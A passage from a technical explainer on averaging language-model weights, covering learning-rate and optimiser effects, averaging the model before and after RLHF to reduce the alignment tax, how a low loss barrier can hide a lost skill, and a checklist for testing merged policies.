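After one step the second term is zero, so averaging the task vectors gives exactly the same result as one step on the members' average loss. Later steps add the second term, which depends on each member's own curvature, and the average moves away from the result of joint training. For large K this term grows with (Kη)², so doubling the learning rate should do about as much harm as doubling the number of steps.

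Direct evidence about the learning rate in language models is scarce. Kozodoi and colleagues held the rate constant, and the clearest evidence still comes from image-classifier soups, which failed mostly when their members were trained at high rates. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, which language-model developers don't use. In WARP, longer reinforcement-learning runs gave better merged policies, at least by the reward model's scores, so the formula doesn't show that policies should stop training early. Developers can save checkpoints during each run and compare merges at several run lengths without extra training.

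### The choice of optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the update to each weight separately. Muon, a newer rule, adjusts whole weight matrices so that an update has about the same strength in every direction. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of optimiser affects which solutions connect. They prove that in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions allowed by one optimiser's constraints form a connected set. They also construct a narrow network in which every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution crosses a barrier.

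Their experiments used GPT-2 models of 30 to 50 million weights, trained from scratch on five text datasets. After aligning the models with the transformer method of Theus and colleagues, they still found these barriers between models trained with the same optimiser:

| Path | AdamW pairs | Muon pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.18 to 0.43 |
| Path with one trained bend | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

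The optimiser made little difference here compared with the shape of the path between the models. The bent path has a low barrier, but the bend has to be trained, so this doesn't help anyone who wants a plain average of their weights.

Zhang and colleagues also built bent paths between AdamW and Muon models. In one example, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along the whole path. On text from a different dataset, models along such paths had a lower loss than interpolating between the endpoints' losses would predict. Mixing optimisers may therefore add useful diversity, but the comparison is with the interpolated loss, not the better endpoint's, and the bend received its own training. The study covers separately pre-trained models, so it doesn't establish whether policies fine-tuned from one model with different optimisers average well. Using one optimiser for all members is the cautious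 choice until someone tests this.

### Averaging the model before and after RLHF

RLHF can damage a model's general abilities, which is called the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tried to reduce it by averaging the weights of the SFT model and the policy that RLHF produced from it. This is the same operation as WARP's step back towards the start, except that the share of RLHF's change the model keeps is written α instead of η. Only one RLHF run is involved, so there are no independent errors to cancel.

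The main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. For RLHF, the researchers repeatedly sampled 32 replies to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the reply with the highest reward. They tested the model on common-sense and exam questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose during training, reading comprehension and translation declined steadily. The common-sense scores improved at first and then fell, so a developer who checked only those scores early in training would have missed the decline in the other abilities.

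Lin and colleagues varied the settings of each remedy and compared the resulting curves of reward against each ability. The alternatives to model averaging included stopping RLHF early, penalising changes to the weights, training only LoRA adapters, imitating the SFT model's outputs, and averaging the weights over time. All of them reduced the loss of ability but also lowered reward. Model averaging kept more ability at a given reward than nearly all of them. In separate runs with PPO, it also beat KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With weaker penalties, PPO collapsed before reaching its best reward, consistently across more than 20 runs. This makes the gibberish from SALSA's PPO baseline, which used a penalty of 0.01, less likely to have been a chance result.

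Experience replay, which mixes pre-training text into RLHF, was the strongest alternative to averaging. It preserved reading comprehension better than averaging did, but it was worse at preserving common sense and translation. Even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data, it covered only about 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pre-training tokens, so some abilities probably had few examples. Replay also requires the pre-training data, which most developers who start from somebody else's model don't have.

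The researchers then split the 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. Their explanation is a model in which each of two networks relies on n features, n₀ of them shared, and any feature can fail. If the two tasks are similar, averaging strengthens the signal by a factor of

√( 2n / (n + n₀) )

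This is 1.41 when the networks share no features and 1 when they share all of them. Early layers represent words and other basics that most tasks need, so tasks look more alike there and averaging should help more. For unrelated tasks the theory predicts no change, but it must be incomplete, because merged experts often lose accuracy on their own tasks.

Heterogeneous model averaging, the method that Lin and colleagues built on this finding, gives each group of layers its own ratio:

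1. Choose the overall share α.
2. Collect about 2,000 high-reward replies from the RLHF policy.
3. Search for the three ratios that make those replies most probable, while keeping their mean equal to α. With α = 0.4, for instance, the ratios might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

The search needs no data from the abilities at risk. It relies on the assumption that the same mean ratio causes about the same amount of forgetting. This holds only roughly, since using nine groups instead of three at the same mean ratio raised reward but lowered reading comprehension. Tuning directly on one ability can harm others. When the researchers used an earlier method, AdaMerging, to fit 26 separate ratios to reading comprehension, the resulting model did poorly on common sense.

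They also applied the three-group method to two public 7-billion-weight chat models trained with DPO. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Averaged by layer group | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
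| Averaged by layer group | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved slightly. The first win-rate gain corresponds to about ten instructions and the second to fewer than two. The table doesn't include the SFT models, so it doesn't show how far averaging reduced the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 to reduce the tax without hurting alignment. This keeps only a fifth of RLHF's change to the weights, and it would be surprising if that left alignment unharmed in general. A developer should measure how the tax and alignment vary with α in their own model before adopting this value.

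### How a low barrier can hide a lost ability

The loss barrier describes an average over a dataset, so a large loss on a rare skill can disappear among small gains on common ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that two policies score the same on each of three skills and a developer tests their midpoint:

| Skill | Share of the test | Each policy | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 60% | 80 | 82 |
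| Programming | 35% | 70 | 72 |
| Arithmetic | 5% | 60 | 22 |
| Weighted mean | | 75.5 | 75.5 |

The mean score is unchanged, so by this measure there is no barrier, but the model has lost most of its arithmetic ability. If the mean stays the same and every other skill gains g points, a skill that makes up a share w of the test can lose g(1−w)/w points. Here g is 2 and w is 0.05, so the loss is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 points.

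Language-model loss also hides failures because it is averaged over tokens, while users care about whole answers. Suppose a single wrong token spoils a 100-token calculation. If each token is right 99% of the time, the answer is right 37% of the time. At 97% per token, the answer is right only 5% of the time, although the loss per token has risen by just 0.02.

In the Qwen experiments, the mean barrier between pairs of experts stayed below 0.35 even after the longest training, a level Kozodoi and colleagues call moderate. Plain averaging still lowered scores by up to 45 points on individual domains such as mathematics, and at 4 billion weights it removed most of the model's refusals. The barrier was measured between pairs, but the merged model combined five experts and lay on none of the lines between them. "Moderate" may also understate the barrier, since 0.35 is not far below the 0.41 that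 remained between separately pre-trained language models after alignment.

### A test before using an averaged policy

A practitioner can check most of these conditions without more model training. The procedure below combines the controls that studies of averaging used or should have used.

1. **Check descent and format.** Confirm from the training records that all members descend from the same pre-trained weights, since matching layer sizes don't prove it. The vocabularies must match entry by entry. If two developers each added a different chat marker in the same position, averaging would blend two unrelated tokens. With LoRA, multiply out each adapter's two matrices before averaging, because the separate factors can cancel, as the weights of the two-weight network uvx did.

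2. **Set the limits in advance.** List the abilities that matter, including refusals and rarely used skills, and decide how large a loss is acceptable for each. With 1,000 questions and a score near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a limit of one point would need a much larger test.

3. **Measure along the line.** For two members, test α = 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. For more, test the average itself and the midpoints between it and each member. At every point record the loss, the reward and each ability separately. Score the replies with a second judge as well. Five points, six abilities and 1,000 prompts each come to 30,000 replies, under 3% of what one standard WARP run generates.

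4. **Compare with the alternatives.** Choose the best member on separate data, so that luck on the final test doesn't favour it. Run the prediction ensemble to see how much accuracy the cheaper average gives up. Then train one policy for as long as all the members together. This is the most expensive comparison and the one that the published work most often lacks, but without it a gain from averaging may only be a gain from more training. Moving a single member back towards the shared start is a cheap further control.

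5. **Repeat on unfamiliar inputs.** Use prompts from other sources, subjects and languages, and keep them out of every earlier choice, including the choice of α.

If one ability fails, the developer should retest it with new prompts before rejecting the average, because when twenty abilities are tested, one or two can easily cross a limit by chance. If it fails again, a different α, earlier checkpoints or fewer members may restore it. If none of these works, the developer can keep the best member or distil the members into one model.
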